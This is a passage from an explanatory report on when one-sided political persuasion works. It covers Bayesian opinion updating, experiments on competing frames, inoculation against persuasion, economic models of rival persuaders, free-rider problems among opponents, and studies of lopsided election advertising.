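The trials leave firm prior opinions and saturation as serious candidates. Bartels, in his 1993 article on the 1980 presidential campaign, used a model that covers both. It applies Bayes' rule, a formula for combining new evidence with what one already believes. Each voter has an opinion about a candidate, such as a rating from 0 to 100, and holds it with a certain precision. Formally, precision is one divided by the variance, so a voter with a high precision is confident that the rating is about right. A message also has a position on the scale and a precision, which is the weight the voter gives it. The voter then updates as follows:

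new opinion = (old opinion × old precision + message × message precision) / (old precision + message precision)

new precision = old precision + message precision

The new opinion is a weighted average, and precision only goes up. Suppose a voter rates Adams at 50 with a precision of 1, and every message also has a precision of 1. A message that puts Adams at 80 raises the rating to (50 + 80) / 2 = 65 and the precision to 2. Baker's campaign replies with a message at 20, which returns the rating to (65 × 2 + 20) / 3 = 50 but raises the precision to 3. Another message at 80 therefore raises the rating only to (50 × 3 + 80) / 4 = 57.5.

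The first message raised the voter's rating by 15 points. The reply returned the rating to where it started but left the voter harder to move, so the next message raised it by only half as much, 7.5 points. A trial of that next message would still detect the 7.5-point effect despite the earlier cancellation, because voters who received the message would be at 57.5 and voters who did not would be at 50.

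Without any reply, three messages at 80 would bring the voter to (50 + 3 × 80) / 4 = 72.5. A voter who started with a precision of 20 would reach only (50 × 20 + 3 × 80) / 23, or about 53.9, after the same three messages. The table shows the effect of one more message at 80 in these cases and in some cases with more messages.

| Starting precision | Messages heard so far | Rating | Precision | Effect of one more message at 80 |
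|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 50 | 1 | +15 |
| 1 | 1 for Adams, 1 reply | 50 | 3 | +7.5 |
| 1 | 3 for Adams, no reply | 72.5 | 4 | +1.5 |
| 1 | 14 for Adams, 14 replies | 50 | 29 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 14 for Adams, no reply | 78 | 15 | +0.1 |
| 20 | none | 50 | 20 | +1.4 |
| 20 | 3 for Adams, no reply | 53.9 | 23 | +1.1 |

One more message moves a voter by about one point or less, whether the voter has already heard fourteen messages from each side or fourteen from Adams alone. A trial would need to be very large to distinguish either effect from zero. But the first voter is still at 50, while the second is at 78. In the one-sided case, another message adds little because the earlier ones have already moved the voter.

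The two voters in the bottom rows are hard to move because they held firm opinions before any of these messages arrived, not because of saturation. A trial of a single message could not distinguish them from the voter who has heard fourteen exchanges. That would require a record of what people thought and heard earlier.

Bartels had such a record for part of 1980, from 758 people interviewed in February, June and September. Simple estimates implied that these people had gained more than 80 percent of their September information about the candidates and issues since February. Once he corrected for errors in the survey answers, the figure fell to a little over a third. By that estimate, a rating of 50 would have risen only to about 60, even if everything a voter learned during those months had pointed to 80.

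Bartels concluded that media effects during presidential campaigns are often modest because opinions are already strong and the messages seldom conflict sharply with them. Some effects did cancel out in 1980, when television news changed views of President Carter's competence in one direction during the first half of the period and in the other direction during the second. Bartels expected consistent messages favoring one side to produce sizable changes over time. He also thought it natural to suppose that the media had helped form the opinions people already held in February, though his interviews started too late to test this.

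Bartels was unsure that people reason this way, and defended the rule as a useful accounting device. The arithmetic above also treats every message as new information. Under Bayes' rule, a voter who recognizes the tenth advertisement as a repeat of the first has no reason to move further, so an unopposed persuader with one argument might stop moving voters well short of 78.

### Party loyalty or learning

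The same model can include party loyalty. A loyal Democrat might give a Republican message a precision near zero, or take a different message from the same news report. Bartels allowed for the second possibility, and estimated that party loyalty shifted the messages people absorbed in 1980 by an average of 15 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 10 points for regularly watching television news. So when a message fails, it is hard to tell whether voters resisted it or had already learned enough.

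Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tried to determine whether voters stay loyal whatever they learn or update their views in a roughly Bayesian way. In four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential election, they showed 291 messages to a total of 113,742 people. If voters stay loyal, messages should have little effect regardless of which candidate they concern or how much information they carry. If voters are roughly Bayesian, messages should have larger effects when they concern a candidate people know less about and when they carry more information. The election suited this test because voters knew less about Biden than about Trump, who had been president for almost four years.

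The results supported learning as the explanation. According to the abstract in Democracy Chronicles' *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, voters were more persuadable with information about the candidates they knew less about, and more informative messages worked better. The messages changed votes as well as ratings, and led some people to abandon their own party's candidate. Voters also learned from messages about Trump, which changed how they rated him on the subject of the message but barely changed his overall rating, as expected under the model for a candidate about whom voters already have precise beliefs.

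This weakens the claim that partisans cannot be persuaded, but party loyalty may still partly explain the small effects. Broockman and Kalla say only that it is not the whole explanation. Nobody can randomly assign how well known a presidential candidate is, and Trump and Biden differed in many other ways. People also saw the messages in a survey, where they had little else to look at.

The 2020 results offer another explanation for the larger effects in primaries and on ballot measures among the 49 field experiments. Kalla and Broockman had linked these effects to the absence of party labels. But voters usually know less about primary candidates and ballot proposals than about a presidential nominee, so weaker prior opinions would produce the same pattern. The Oregon mailing fits this explanation well, because it gave people new information about an issue they cared about.

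### Which causes depend on an opponent

Some causes of a marginal null would remain without an opponent. People who skip political messages would still skip them, messages that offend as many people as they attract would still gain nothing, and people would still forget what they had heard. Kalla and Broockman suggest that early persuasion fades because competing information arrives as the election approaches, and silencing the other side would partly prevent that. But the effect of the Perry advertisements disappeared within a week, many months before the general election, which looks more like forgetting.

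Without an opposing campaign, voters would also still have firm opinions, at least at first. In the model, a voter who starts at 50 with a precision of 20 needs twenty unopposed messages at 80 to reach 65, while a voter with a precision of 1 needs only one. An unopposed persuader can eventually move the firmer voter that far if it keeps finding new things to say and the audience keeps listening. A null result from a trial among people with firm opinions is therefore good evidence that one more message would do little even without opposition, but much weaker evidence that a campaign left unanswered for years would do little.

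Partisan resistance to a message depends on whether people still connect its subject with a party. Even without Baker's advertisements, lifelong Democrats would know which candidate is the Democrat. On a new issue, though, a party's supporters often learn from the message's opponents that they ought to object. If nobody told them, they might judge the message as they would a ballot measure with no party label.

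Only part of saturation depends on the opponent. A persuader's own repetition produces some of it and would do so without a rival, but by then the audience would mostly agree with the persuader. News coverage also produces some, whether or not a rival campaigns. The part that comes from hearing replies would never build up if no one had ever replied, but it would remain if the opponent fell silent halfway through. After the fourteen exchanges in the table, the voter's rating is 50 with a precision of 29, and fourteen more messages at 80, now unanswered, would raise the rating only to about 60. If Baker had never replied, Adams's first fourteen messages would have raised it to 78. On this model, a persuader gains much more from being the only voice on a subject from the start than from silencing an opponent after a long argument.

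## How much opposition it takes to blunt a message

A persuader can go unanswered, or nearly so, for several reasons, and some of them last longer than others. Suppose a company wants to buy a town's water utility. Voters will decide on the sale in a referendum, and the company campaigns for a yes vote. The opposition could fall short in five ways:

- Absent: nobody both wants to argue against the sale and is able to.
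- Weak: a residents' group argues against the sale, but its leaflets reach few voters or convince few of those who read them.
- Late: the group makes a good case to everyone, but only after voters have heard the company's side for a month.
- Divided: ten local businesses would lose from the sale and could afford a strong reply together, but each decides separately whether to pay for one.
- Unaware: people who would object don't know that there is a campaign, perhaps because the company pays for newspaper articles that do not carry its name.

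Unless the opposition is weak, voters may hear only the company's arguments for a time. The conditions differ in how this period might end. If the opposition is late, its reply is already coming. Unaware opponents may start replying as soon as a journalist finds out who paid for the articles, and divided opponents as soon as somebody organizes them. If there is no opposition, the company's success depends on whether voters forget its arguments or think of objections themselves. The conditions can also combine, because opponents who discover a campaign after a month may then wait for one another to answer it.

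### Experiments with competing messages

Many of the experiments that directly vary the opposition a message faces are about framing, which means describing an issue in a way that emphasizes one consideration. For example, a newspaper might present an extremist group's rally as a matter of free speech or public safety.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames by asking adults and college students about such a rally and about a plan to limit urban growth. Some participants read a frame from one side, some read frames from both sides, and a control group read none. Chong and Druckman also varied how often a frame appeared and how convincing it was, as rated beforehand by other people. On urban growth, the strong arguments were preserving open space, in favor of the plan, and its economic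 cost, against it. A weak argument against the plan was that voters might not be competent to judge it.

A frame's quality mattered more than how often it was repeated. Competition changed the effects of frames but did not remove them. When two strong frames opposed each other, people tended to end up between the positions that each frame alone would have produced. A weak frame did not cancel a strong one, and sometimes it backfired and made people more favorable to the strong side.

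If a weak argument backfires, the effects of rival messages don't simply add. Suppose average support for the growth plan is 50 on a 100-point scale without any message, 60 after a strong argument for it and 48 after a weak argument against it. If the effects add, people who read both arguments should end up at 58. If the weak argument makes the strong one look better, they might end up at 62, and the opponent would have done better to stay silent. Testing two equally strong arguments on opposite sides wouldn't show whether effects add, because support would also end up at 50 if people who read both ignored them.

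*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing across a wider range of issues. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but the effects were small in the more realistic studies where frames competed, and effects on behavior were negligible. By a common convention, a medium effect moves the average by half a standard deviation and a small one by a fifth. If opinions follow a bell curve, a medium effect moves a person from the middle of the audience to a position above 69 percent of it, and a small effect moves them above 58 percent.

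This comparison suggests that competition removes more than half of a frame's effect, but part of the gap may have other causes, because the 138 experiments covered different issues and used different methods. Experiments that randomly assign people to hear one side or both, as Chong and Druckman's did, provide better evidence of competition's effect, though on fewer issues. Given the result for behavior, an unopposed persuader may change how people talk about an issue without changing what they do.

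Whether a weak reply can blunt a strong message depends on why the reply is weak. A residents' group with poor arguments against a company's campaign may gain nothing by printing more leaflets. A group with good arguments whose leaflets reach only a tenth of the voters may fully offset the campaign among that tenth and have no effect on the rest, so more money would help it much more.

Experiments on unfamiliar issues probably overstate what an unopposed message can do on familiar ones. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. When shown frames or party cues, voters fell back on their existing party attachments, whichever direction the frame or cue pointed. Because the experiment took place during the campaign, it cannot show how the same voters would have responded if only one side had campaigned.

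### When the reply comes later

Participants in the 2007 experiments who read both sides did so in one sitting. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments in which some people received the opposing messages days or weeks apart. One was about the Patriot Act, which expanded American government surveillance after the September 2001 attacks, and the other was about urban growth. Opposing messages that arrived together canceled each other out. When they arrived at different times, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

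A hypothetical example shows how large this advantage could be. Suppose a message raises support for the water sale by 10 points, and its remaining effect halves every week. After three weeks, the effect is 1.25 points. If an equally effective reply arrives then, support falls to 8.75 points below where it started. A reply half as effective still leaves support 3.75 points below the start. So a reply too weak to cancel a message heard on the same day can outweigh one heard three weeks earlier, if it persuades people at all.

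The company could prevent this by repeating its message until the vote. It would have to do much the same even without opponents, because its gain would otherwise fade.

People who thought carefully about the information as it arrived held more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message. In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman encouraged this by asking some participants how each statement affected their support for the law, while asking others only how dynamic the statement's wording was. The timing of a reply may therefore matter less when people care enough about a subject to judge each message as it arrives.

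In a further experiment, reported in *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman varied when and how often people saw replies. Under some conditions, people who were motivated to form strong opinions in response to the first frames tended to defend those opinions against the replies. They conclude that the best strategy for replying depends on the audience. Opponents of the water sale might do well to save their money for the last week if voters are paying little attention, but waiting could be a serious mistake if voters are forming firm views from the start.

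Replying late does the most harm when people have already acted. A good argument against the sale can still reverse opinion a week before the referendum, but a week afterwards the town may already have signed the contract. An unopposed persuader who needs a single decision has to keep its advantage only until then, while one who needs lasting support also has to withstand every later reply.

### Beliefs that have never met an objection

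People who have heard only one side may be confident in their view and still be easily persuaded out of it. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, studied this using cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear anyone dispute them. Two examples were that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if possible and that penicillin had almost always been of great benefit to mankind.

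McGuire assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them, so they remain confident but never learn how to answer an objection. He compared them to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who has no resistance to disease. A weakened virus can prepare that person for a later infection. Inoculation against persuasion applies the same idea to beliefs, and McGuire expected that hearing an objection together with its refutation would prepare people for a later attack.

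He told 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. The students read messages of about 600 words on health topics and underlined the main point of each paragraph. An attack presented two arguments against a truism, along with purported facts. A supportive defense gave two arguments for the truism, and a refutational defense described two arguments against it and refuted them. The defense came before the attack for some beliefs and after it for others. The attack used either the arguments refuted in the refutational defense or different ones.

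At the end, the students rated their agreement with the truisms on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 for truisms they had read nothing about and 9.94 for those they had seen attacked without a defense, a drop of 2.50 points. The table shows the averages for truisms on which they had read both an attack and a defense.

| Defense | Attack used refuted arguments, defense first | Attack used refuted arguments, defense afterwards | Attack used new arguments, defense first | Attack used new arguments, defense afterwards |
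|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | n/a | n/a | 10.54 | 10.42 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 12.31 | 9.96 | 9.62 |
| Both | 11.51 | 12.19 | 11.25 | 11.66 |

A refutation alone, read before the attack, prevented almost nine-tenths of the drop when the attack used the arguments it had answered, but practically none when the attack used new ones. According to McGuire, other studies had found some protection against new arguments, though less than against the refuted ones. Refutations combined with supportive arguments worked better against new arguments, preventing about half of the drop when they came first.

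The supportive defense raised average agreement to 13.48 when no attack followed, the highest in the experiment. When an attack did follow, the defense prevented only about a quarter of the drop in agreement, and this effect was not statistically significant. A persuader that repeats only its own side is doing much the same thing, so it may win strong agreement but do little to help people resist a reply.

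This conflicts with the Bayesian model of opinion change, in which every message a person hears makes the next one less effective. On that model, a lifetime of hearing that people should brush their teeth ought to protect the belief well. One explanation is that the students had heard the conclusion many times but very few reasons for it, so they had much less evidence than their agreement suggested.

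The average student still agreed with the truisms after reading an unanswered attack, scoring above the scale's midpoint of 8. The attack was also unusually hard to avoid, because the students had to read it and mark its main points. If people outside a laboratory avoid objections, as McGuire assumed, an unopposed persuader's audience may keep its fragile opinions for years because it never hears a reply.

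If the attack stands for the persuader's campaign and the defense for its opponents' efforts, the results also bear on opponents who respond late or do not know the campaign's arguments. A defense worked about equally well before or after the attack, but the whole experiment took place in one two-hour session, so it does not show how well a defense would work after a month. Opponents who do not know the campaign's arguments have a harder problem, because the refutation helped only against the arguments it addressed. They could only offer general arguments for the existing belief, which did little on their own.

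McGuire's students had held their beliefs long before the experiment. A 1953 experiment by Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis studied opinions that a message had only just created. High-school students heard a recorded radio program arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. One version gave only the arguments for this forecast, while another also discussed the arguments against it. A week later, some students from each group heard a second program that argued the opposite. The table gives the net percentage of students who had moved towards the first program's conclusion by the end.

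| First program | No opposing program | Opposing program a week later |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64 | 2 |
| Two-sided | 69 | 61 |

Before the reply, the one-sided program worked almost as well as the two-sided one. After it, the one-sided program lost nearly all of its effect, while the two-sided program kept most of its own. A researcher who measured opinions only before the reply would have missed most of this difference.

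Few teenagers in the early 1950s can have known much about Soviet bomb production, so this opinion was probably easy to create and to destroy. The students had also heard only one program in its favor. People who have believed something for years, defended it to their friends or acted on it may give it up less readily. Even so, the experiment suggests that the size of an unopposed message's effect is not a reliable guide to how long the effect will last.

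It also suggests that a persuader expecting a reply can raise the likely objections first and answer them while nobody else is there to put them more strongly. An unopposed persuader is in a good position to inoculate its audience against later critics. Its success would then be fragile only if it failed to foresee what those critics would say.

### When rival persuaders bring out the truth

In the experiments, a reply is another attempt to persuade, and it can work whether or not it is accurate. Economists have asked instead whether an audience will learn the truth when it has to rely on people who want to influence it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts described conditions under which competition among such people reveals the truth even to a naive audience.

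Suppose the town has agreed to sell its water utility for whatever voters believe it is worth. The company wants a low price, and a taxpayers' association wants a high one. Both have a copy of an audit that values the utility at $40 million. Each can show voters the audit or withhold it, but neither can forge one.

The association gains by showing voters the audit if they believe the utility is worth $30 million, and the company gains by showing it if they believe the utility is worth $50 million. The price settles at $40 million, the only value at which neither side gains from further disclosure. Voters do not have to guess what one side is hiding, because the other side will disclose it.

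The argument depends on these assumptions:

1. Each side knows the truth.
2. Each side can prove the truth, and neither can get away with a false claim.
3. Proof costs nothing, and voters pay attention to it.
4. Whenever voters are about to make a different decision from the one they would make with full information, at least one side would prefer the fully informed decision.

Here, competition moves voters to $40 million, and a persuader whose claims are accurate and complete loses nothing by facing an opponent. If opposing messages of equal strength cancelled out, voters would stay where they started, even if that was $30 million.

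Milgrom and Roberts also showed that a sufficiently suspicious audience sometimes doesn't need an opponent. Suppose the audit could value the utility at $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50 million, and only the company has a copy. If the value is $10 million, the company will show the audit. Silence therefore implies at least $20 million, so the company will also show an audit of $20 million. The same reasoning continues up to $50 million, so voters can take silence to mean that the utility is worth $50 million.

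For this to work, voters must know that the company has an audit and that it wants a low price. If the company campaigns through articles that do not carry its name, voters have no reason to be suspicious of what the articles leave out. Hiding the source can therefore remove both protections, because opponents do not reply and readers do not discount what they read.

The result also fails if voters cannot check claims. The company says the utility is worth $20 million, the association says $60 million, and neither has proof. If voters split the difference, they arrive at the correct $40 million, but then the company does better by saying $10 million and the association by saying $70 million or more. Each side will name the figure that helps it most, regardless of what the utility is worth, so voters learn nothing about the true value from the figures. Claims without proof can carry some information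 when the speaker's interests partly match the audience's, but here those interests do not match at all.

Adding persuaders also fails to inform voters when the persuaders share an interest. Suppose the only other holder of the audit is a bank that is financing the purchase and also wants a low price. If voters believe the utility is worth only $30 million, both institutions can prove it is worth more, but neither will. Ten more banks with the same interest would not help, so the number of persuaders is a poor measure of how much opposition there is.

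Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica reached a more general result in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017). In their model, each persuader starts with no secret knowledge and chooses what to investigate, and the audience sees the results. An example about a prosecutor, from their earlier work on a single persuader, helps explain what competition adds.

Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can choose how to investigate but must report what he finds. A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. He does better with a less accurate one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Even though the judge knows how the investigation works and reasons correctly, he convicts all 60, because half of them are guilty.

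A defense lawyer who wants as few convictions as possible and can order further investigations would have the 60 cases examined again, showing which 30 defendants are innocent. The judge would then convict only the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor could not undo this, because the judge would have seen the new evidence. If a second prosecutor with the same aim as the first joined instead, neither would order another investigation, and the judge would still convict 60 people.

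In this model a persuader can add information but can't take away what others have revealed. An outcome therefore lasts only if nobody would gain by revealing more, and each added persuader is one more party who might. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that adding persuaders, or making their interests less aligned, cannot reduce the information revealed and tends to increase it. (The model can have several possible outcomes, so the comparison is between whole sets of outcomes. It does not promise that every outcome with three persuaders is more informative than every outcome with two.)

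The result depends on the defense lawyer being able to order any further investigation she likes, at no cost and regardless of what the prosecutor does. It is no longer guaranteed if the prosecutor controls access to the evidence, if the defense lawyer lacks the money or skill to examine it, or if either side can invent results. An opponent who is free to speak may therefore be of little use if they cannot find out what the persuader has left out.

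### Why opponents may leave the reply to each other

Both models assume that replying takes no money or effort. When it does, even opponents who know the truth and could prove it may stay silent. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because a reply helps everyone who would lose from the persuader's success, but only those who contribute to it spend the money or effort.

Suppose ten businesses would face higher water bills if the town sold its utility. A reply to the company's campaign for the sale, such as a mailing to every voter, costs $5,000. Each reply makes the sale less likely, but by less than the one before. The table shows how much each reply reduces the businesses' expected losses.

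| Reply | Worth to each business | Worth to all ten | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Second | $1,500 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Third | $800 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Fourth | $300 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

If the ten businesses acted together, they would pay for three replies, because each of the three is worth more to them jointly than it costs. If each business considered only its own losses, the town would hear one reply at most. A business that paid for a second reply would spend $5,000 and get back only $1,500, while the other nine would receive $13,500 between them.

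Even the first reply may not appear, because each business would rather pay for it than have no reply, but would prefer that another business paid. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analyzed such situations in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose that only the first reply matters and the businesses decide at the same time, without consulting one another. If they all behave alike and choose partly at random, replying and waiting must cost each business the same on average. Replying costs $5,000, and waiting costs $10,000 if nobody else replies, so the chance that nobody else replies must be one half. With two businesses, each stays silent half the time, and both stay silent 25 percent of the time. With ten, each stays silent about 93 percent of the time, and all ten stay silent about 46 percent of the time. The larger group is therefore more likely to leave the company unanswered, even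 though it has more money and more to lose in total.

The calculation holds only if the businesses are alike and cannot coordinate. If they can meet, they may agree to pay $500 each. A large hotel that would lose far more than the others may reply regardless of what they do, and might even pay for the second and third mailings. Trade associations, unions and political parties collect money in advance partly to fund such replies. Some people also reply because they enjoy an argument or want the credit for winning it. A presidential campaign has little difficulty replying, because it already has a staff, a budget and a candidate who badly wants to win.

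Outside elections, often nobody is in that position. A free-rider problem may help explain why none of Kate Smith's rivals in radio advertising disputed her image. A rival who exposed her would have had to pay for the effort and risk annoying her fans, while every other advertiser would have shared the benefit.

A persuader can also make the problem worse by spreading the harm more thinly. If the same first reply were worth $100,000 in total to a hundred businesses instead of ten, it would be worth only $1,000 to each. None would spend $5,000 on it alone, so unless they could share the cost, the company would face no reply, even though the businesses' combined losses were as large as before.

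## Elections and referendums in which one side dominated

If rival campaigns hide each other's effects, those effects should appear when one campaign is much larger than the other, as Iyengar and Simon predicted. But in free elections, the weaker side usually campaigns too, just with less money. Voters may see 300 advertisements for one candidate and 200 for the other. Even a candidate who buys no advertisements appears in the news and usually has a party's name on the ballot. Most of the evidence therefore shows what a persuader gains from a larger share of the messages, though much less of it shows what happens when nobody replies.

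### Why lopsided contests can mislead

Suppose candidates who air twice as many advertisements as their opponents win by an average of ten points. The advertisements may have contributed nothing to that margin. Donors like to back winners, so money may follow popularity. A challenger who cannot raise money may also be inexperienced, or belong to the weaker party in the district, and would have lost anyway.

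Lopsided contests are also often obscure. Voters who know little about the candidates may learn a lot from each advertisement, even if both sides advertise equally. In that case, a researcher who attributes the advertising's effect to the lack of opposition is mistaken, because the effect comes from how little voters knew beforehand.

Donors can also give more to a side because it is in trouble. *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (Rogers and Middleton, 2015) describes conflicting findings on ballot measures that may have resulted from this. Some earlier studies concluded that spending has no effect, others that it works only for the side urging a no vote, and others that it works for both sides. One study suggested that spending by well-funded groups with little grassroots support might even hurt their cause, a pattern one would expect if backers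 spent most on the measures most likely to fail.

Three political scientists analyzed more than 4,500 American races between 2000 and 2018, counting the television advertisements each side aired in the last two months before the election. In presidential races, a simple comparison of counties suggested that a lead of 100 airings gained a candidate 0.158 percentage points of the vote. When the researchers allowed for each county's usual political leaning, the estimate fell to 0.043 points. When they also compared neighboring counties in the same state and year, it fell to 0.018, so nearly nine-tenths of the original association apparently had other causes.

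### Advertisements that reached the wrong state

American presidential campaigns advertise mainly in closely contested states, because nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. But television signals cross state borders, so a station that serves a contested state may also have viewers in a neighboring state that neither candidate is trying to win.

Huber and Arceneaux (2007), in *Identifying the Persuasive Effects of Presidential Advertising*, studied people in uncontested states during the 2000 election. Some of these people saw heavy advertising, in some cases mostly from one side, only because of where their television market lay. The campaigns had not chosen them as likely supporters. Huber and Arceneaux matched records of local broadcasts with responses to a large election survey. They found strong evidence that the advertisements persuaded people,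 but little evidence that viewers learned from them or became more likely to vote.

This is one of the closest cases to an unanswered campaign in a presidential election, though only on television. Viewers could still follow both candidates in the news and watch them debate. The study also measured opinions in a survey, so it does not show how many people later voted differently.

Spenkuch and Toniatti's *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018) applied a similar idea to votes in the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. Federal rules assign almost every American county to a single television market, and campaigns buy advertising for whole markets. Fayette and Shelby are neighboring rural counties in Illinois with about 22,000 people each and similar incomes. Fayette belongs to the St. Louis market, which also serves Missouri, a contested state in 2008. In the sixty days before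 that year's election, stations in the St. Louis market aired thousands of presidential advertisements, while stations in Shelby's market aired fewer than twenty.

Spenkuch and Toniatti compared many such pairs, combining broadcast records with viewership data. When the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin of victory grew by about half a percentage point. If that gain comes from voters switching sides, the candidate's share of the vote rises by only a quarter of a point, because each switch changes the margin by two votes.

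The opponent in this study was outspent locally but usually still advertised. Spenkuch and Toniatti also estimated the effects of each side's advertisements separately. On the whole, a candidate's own advertisements raised support and the rival's lowered it, although some individual estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This fits the first requirement of the cancellation explanation, that both sides' messages have real effects.

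The study is also a limited test of whether those effects add up. If hearing from both sides made voters ignore both, an extra advertisement should have less effect in contested states, where people see the most advertising. Spenkuch and Toniatti found no evidence of such a difference. They also found that each additional advertisement had about as much effect as the one before, within the range they could observe. Both results suggest that an advantage grows steadily with the gap in advertising between the campaigns, rather than jumping when one side stops advertising.

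In 2008, John McCain accepted public funding, which limited his spending, while Barack Obama declined it and could buy far more advertising. Franz and Ridout (2010), in *Political advertising and persuasion in the 2004 and 2008 presidential elections*, found strong persuasive effects in that year's county results. But Obama had raised much of his money from enthusiastic supporters, so his advertising advantage partly reflected his popularity, and a careful comparison has to separate the two. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared neighboring counties and estimated a smaller effect in 2004 than in 2008 and 2012, but chance could explain the difference.

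### Did the advertisements change minds?

A candidate can gain votes without persuading anyone to switch, by bringing out supporters or discouraging the opponent's supporters from voting. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that total advertising had almost no effect on total turnout. They also used individual voting records to compare registered Democrats and Republicans who lived close to market borders. Showing the average adult ten more advertisements for one party than for the other raised turnout among that party's supporters by about 0.8 percentage points relative to the other party's, with estimates ranging from 0.4 to 1.2.

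A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 35 of every 100 adults are registered Democrats and 35 are registered Republicans, and that nine in ten of each vote for their own party when they vote. The change in the Democratic margin, as a share of all adults, is then:

0.8 points × 0.35 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.22 points

A ten-advertisement advantage moved the margin by a total of about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points of the votes cast. Changes in who voted could therefore explain most or all of the effect, without anyone changing their mind about the candidates.

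In the larger analysis of 4,500 races, the researchers instead concluded that advertisements worked mainly by persuading people rather than by changing who voted. If presidential advertisements had brought extra Democrats to the polls, Democratic candidates for other offices on the same ballot should have gained too, but the comparison of neighboring counties showed no such spillover. It also showed no link between an advertising lead and the two parties' relative turnout. Because this disagreement is unresolved, the half-point effect in presidential races is an upper estimate of how much of the margin came from changed minds.

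### Offices that voters know less about

The same analysis compared six kinds of office. The table shows how much vote share a candidate gained from 100 more airings than the opponent, and how much the share changed between a very large disadvantage in airings and a very large advantage (each three standard deviations from the average, close to the extremes seen in practice).

| Office | Gain from a lead of 100 airings (points) | Change from far behind to far ahead (points) |
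|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | 0.5 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 | about 1 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

An extra airing had more than ten times the effect in a race for state treasurer as in a presidential race. The gap in the last column is smaller because candidates for treasurer advertise much less, so even a dominant candidate leads by relatively few airings.

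The larger effects are most likely due to voters knowing less about the candidates. In surveys, almost everyone could rate the presidential candidates, but between 20 and 40 percent could not rate candidates for the House or Senate, and those who could held less extreme opinions of them. Advertising reduced the share of people who could not say where a House or Senate candidate stood, but had no detectable effect on that share for presidential candidates. Voters' greater familiarity with presidential candidates may also explain why Huber and Arceneaux found so little learning in a presidential race.

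A lack of opposition is a less convincing explanation, because the two parties' advertising was close to balanced on average in races for most of these offices. But voters in obscure races hear less about the race from anyone, and so hear fewer replies, and the comparison cannot rule out that this contributed.

The study also provides little evidence about what happens when one side doesn't advertise at all, because the researchers measured only the difference between the two sides' airings. A lead of 1,100 airings to 1,000 counts the same as a lead of 100 to zero, so this measure would hide even a large extra advantage from facing a silent opponent rather than an outspent one.

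Presidential primaries provide a more direct estimate. *Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising in Presidential Primary Elections* presents a statistical model of the primaries from 2000 to 2016. In *Online Appendix to Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising*, Bird and Peress (2025) report what the model predicts if only one candidate advertises. They measure advertising in gross rating points, where 1,000 points means that the average viewer sees an advertisement ten times.

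In the 2000 Democratic primary, ten positive advertisements per viewer would have raised Al Gore's vote share by 1.50 points, or his rival Bill Bradley's by 1.54. Ten attack advertisements per viewer would have gained either candidate about 2.5 points. In the presidential general elections that Spenkuch and Toniatti studied, ten extra advertisements per adult raised vote share by a little over a tenth of a point.

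The absence of rival advertising probably does not explain most of that difference. Primary voters cannot choose by party, and they may learn more from the first ten advertisements than from the hundredth. The prediction also depends on a model, because most serious primary candidates face advertising from their rivals.

In the model, being the only candidate on the air does not make a candidate with 1 percent support competitive. In the 2000 Republican primary, the same ten advertisements would have gained George W. Bush 1.57 points, but Steve Forbes only 0.29 and Gary Bauer 0.07. Each gain is roughly 7 percent of the candidate's share multiplied by everyone else's combined share. A standard model of voting produces this pattern almost automatically, so it is weak evidence of how much advertising would have helped Bauer.

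### A randomized campaign in Texas

The clearest test of one side's television advertising is the 2006 campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, because researchers controlled when and where the ads ran. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising in the opening months of the race. They randomly assigned the launch date and volume of the television ads in 18 media markets, up to about ten viewings per person a week, and used telephone polls to track changes in opinion.

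J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, describes the effects as strong but short-lived in its summary *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. It reports that Perry gained 4.73 points in weeks when the advertisements ran. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero.

Perry probably faced little opposing advertising, but the evidence does not establish whether any of his rivals were on the air at the time. His advertising began about eleven months before the general election, when campaigns are usually quiet. Spenkuch and Toniatti contrast the trial with the competitive setting of a presidential election, in which spending per market was more than ten times as high.

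The researchers assigned the launch dates at random, so statewide advertising by rivals would not have hidden the effect of Perry's ads. But the trial does not show how much smaller the gain would have been if a rival had responded with ads.

### How much the fading of effects matters

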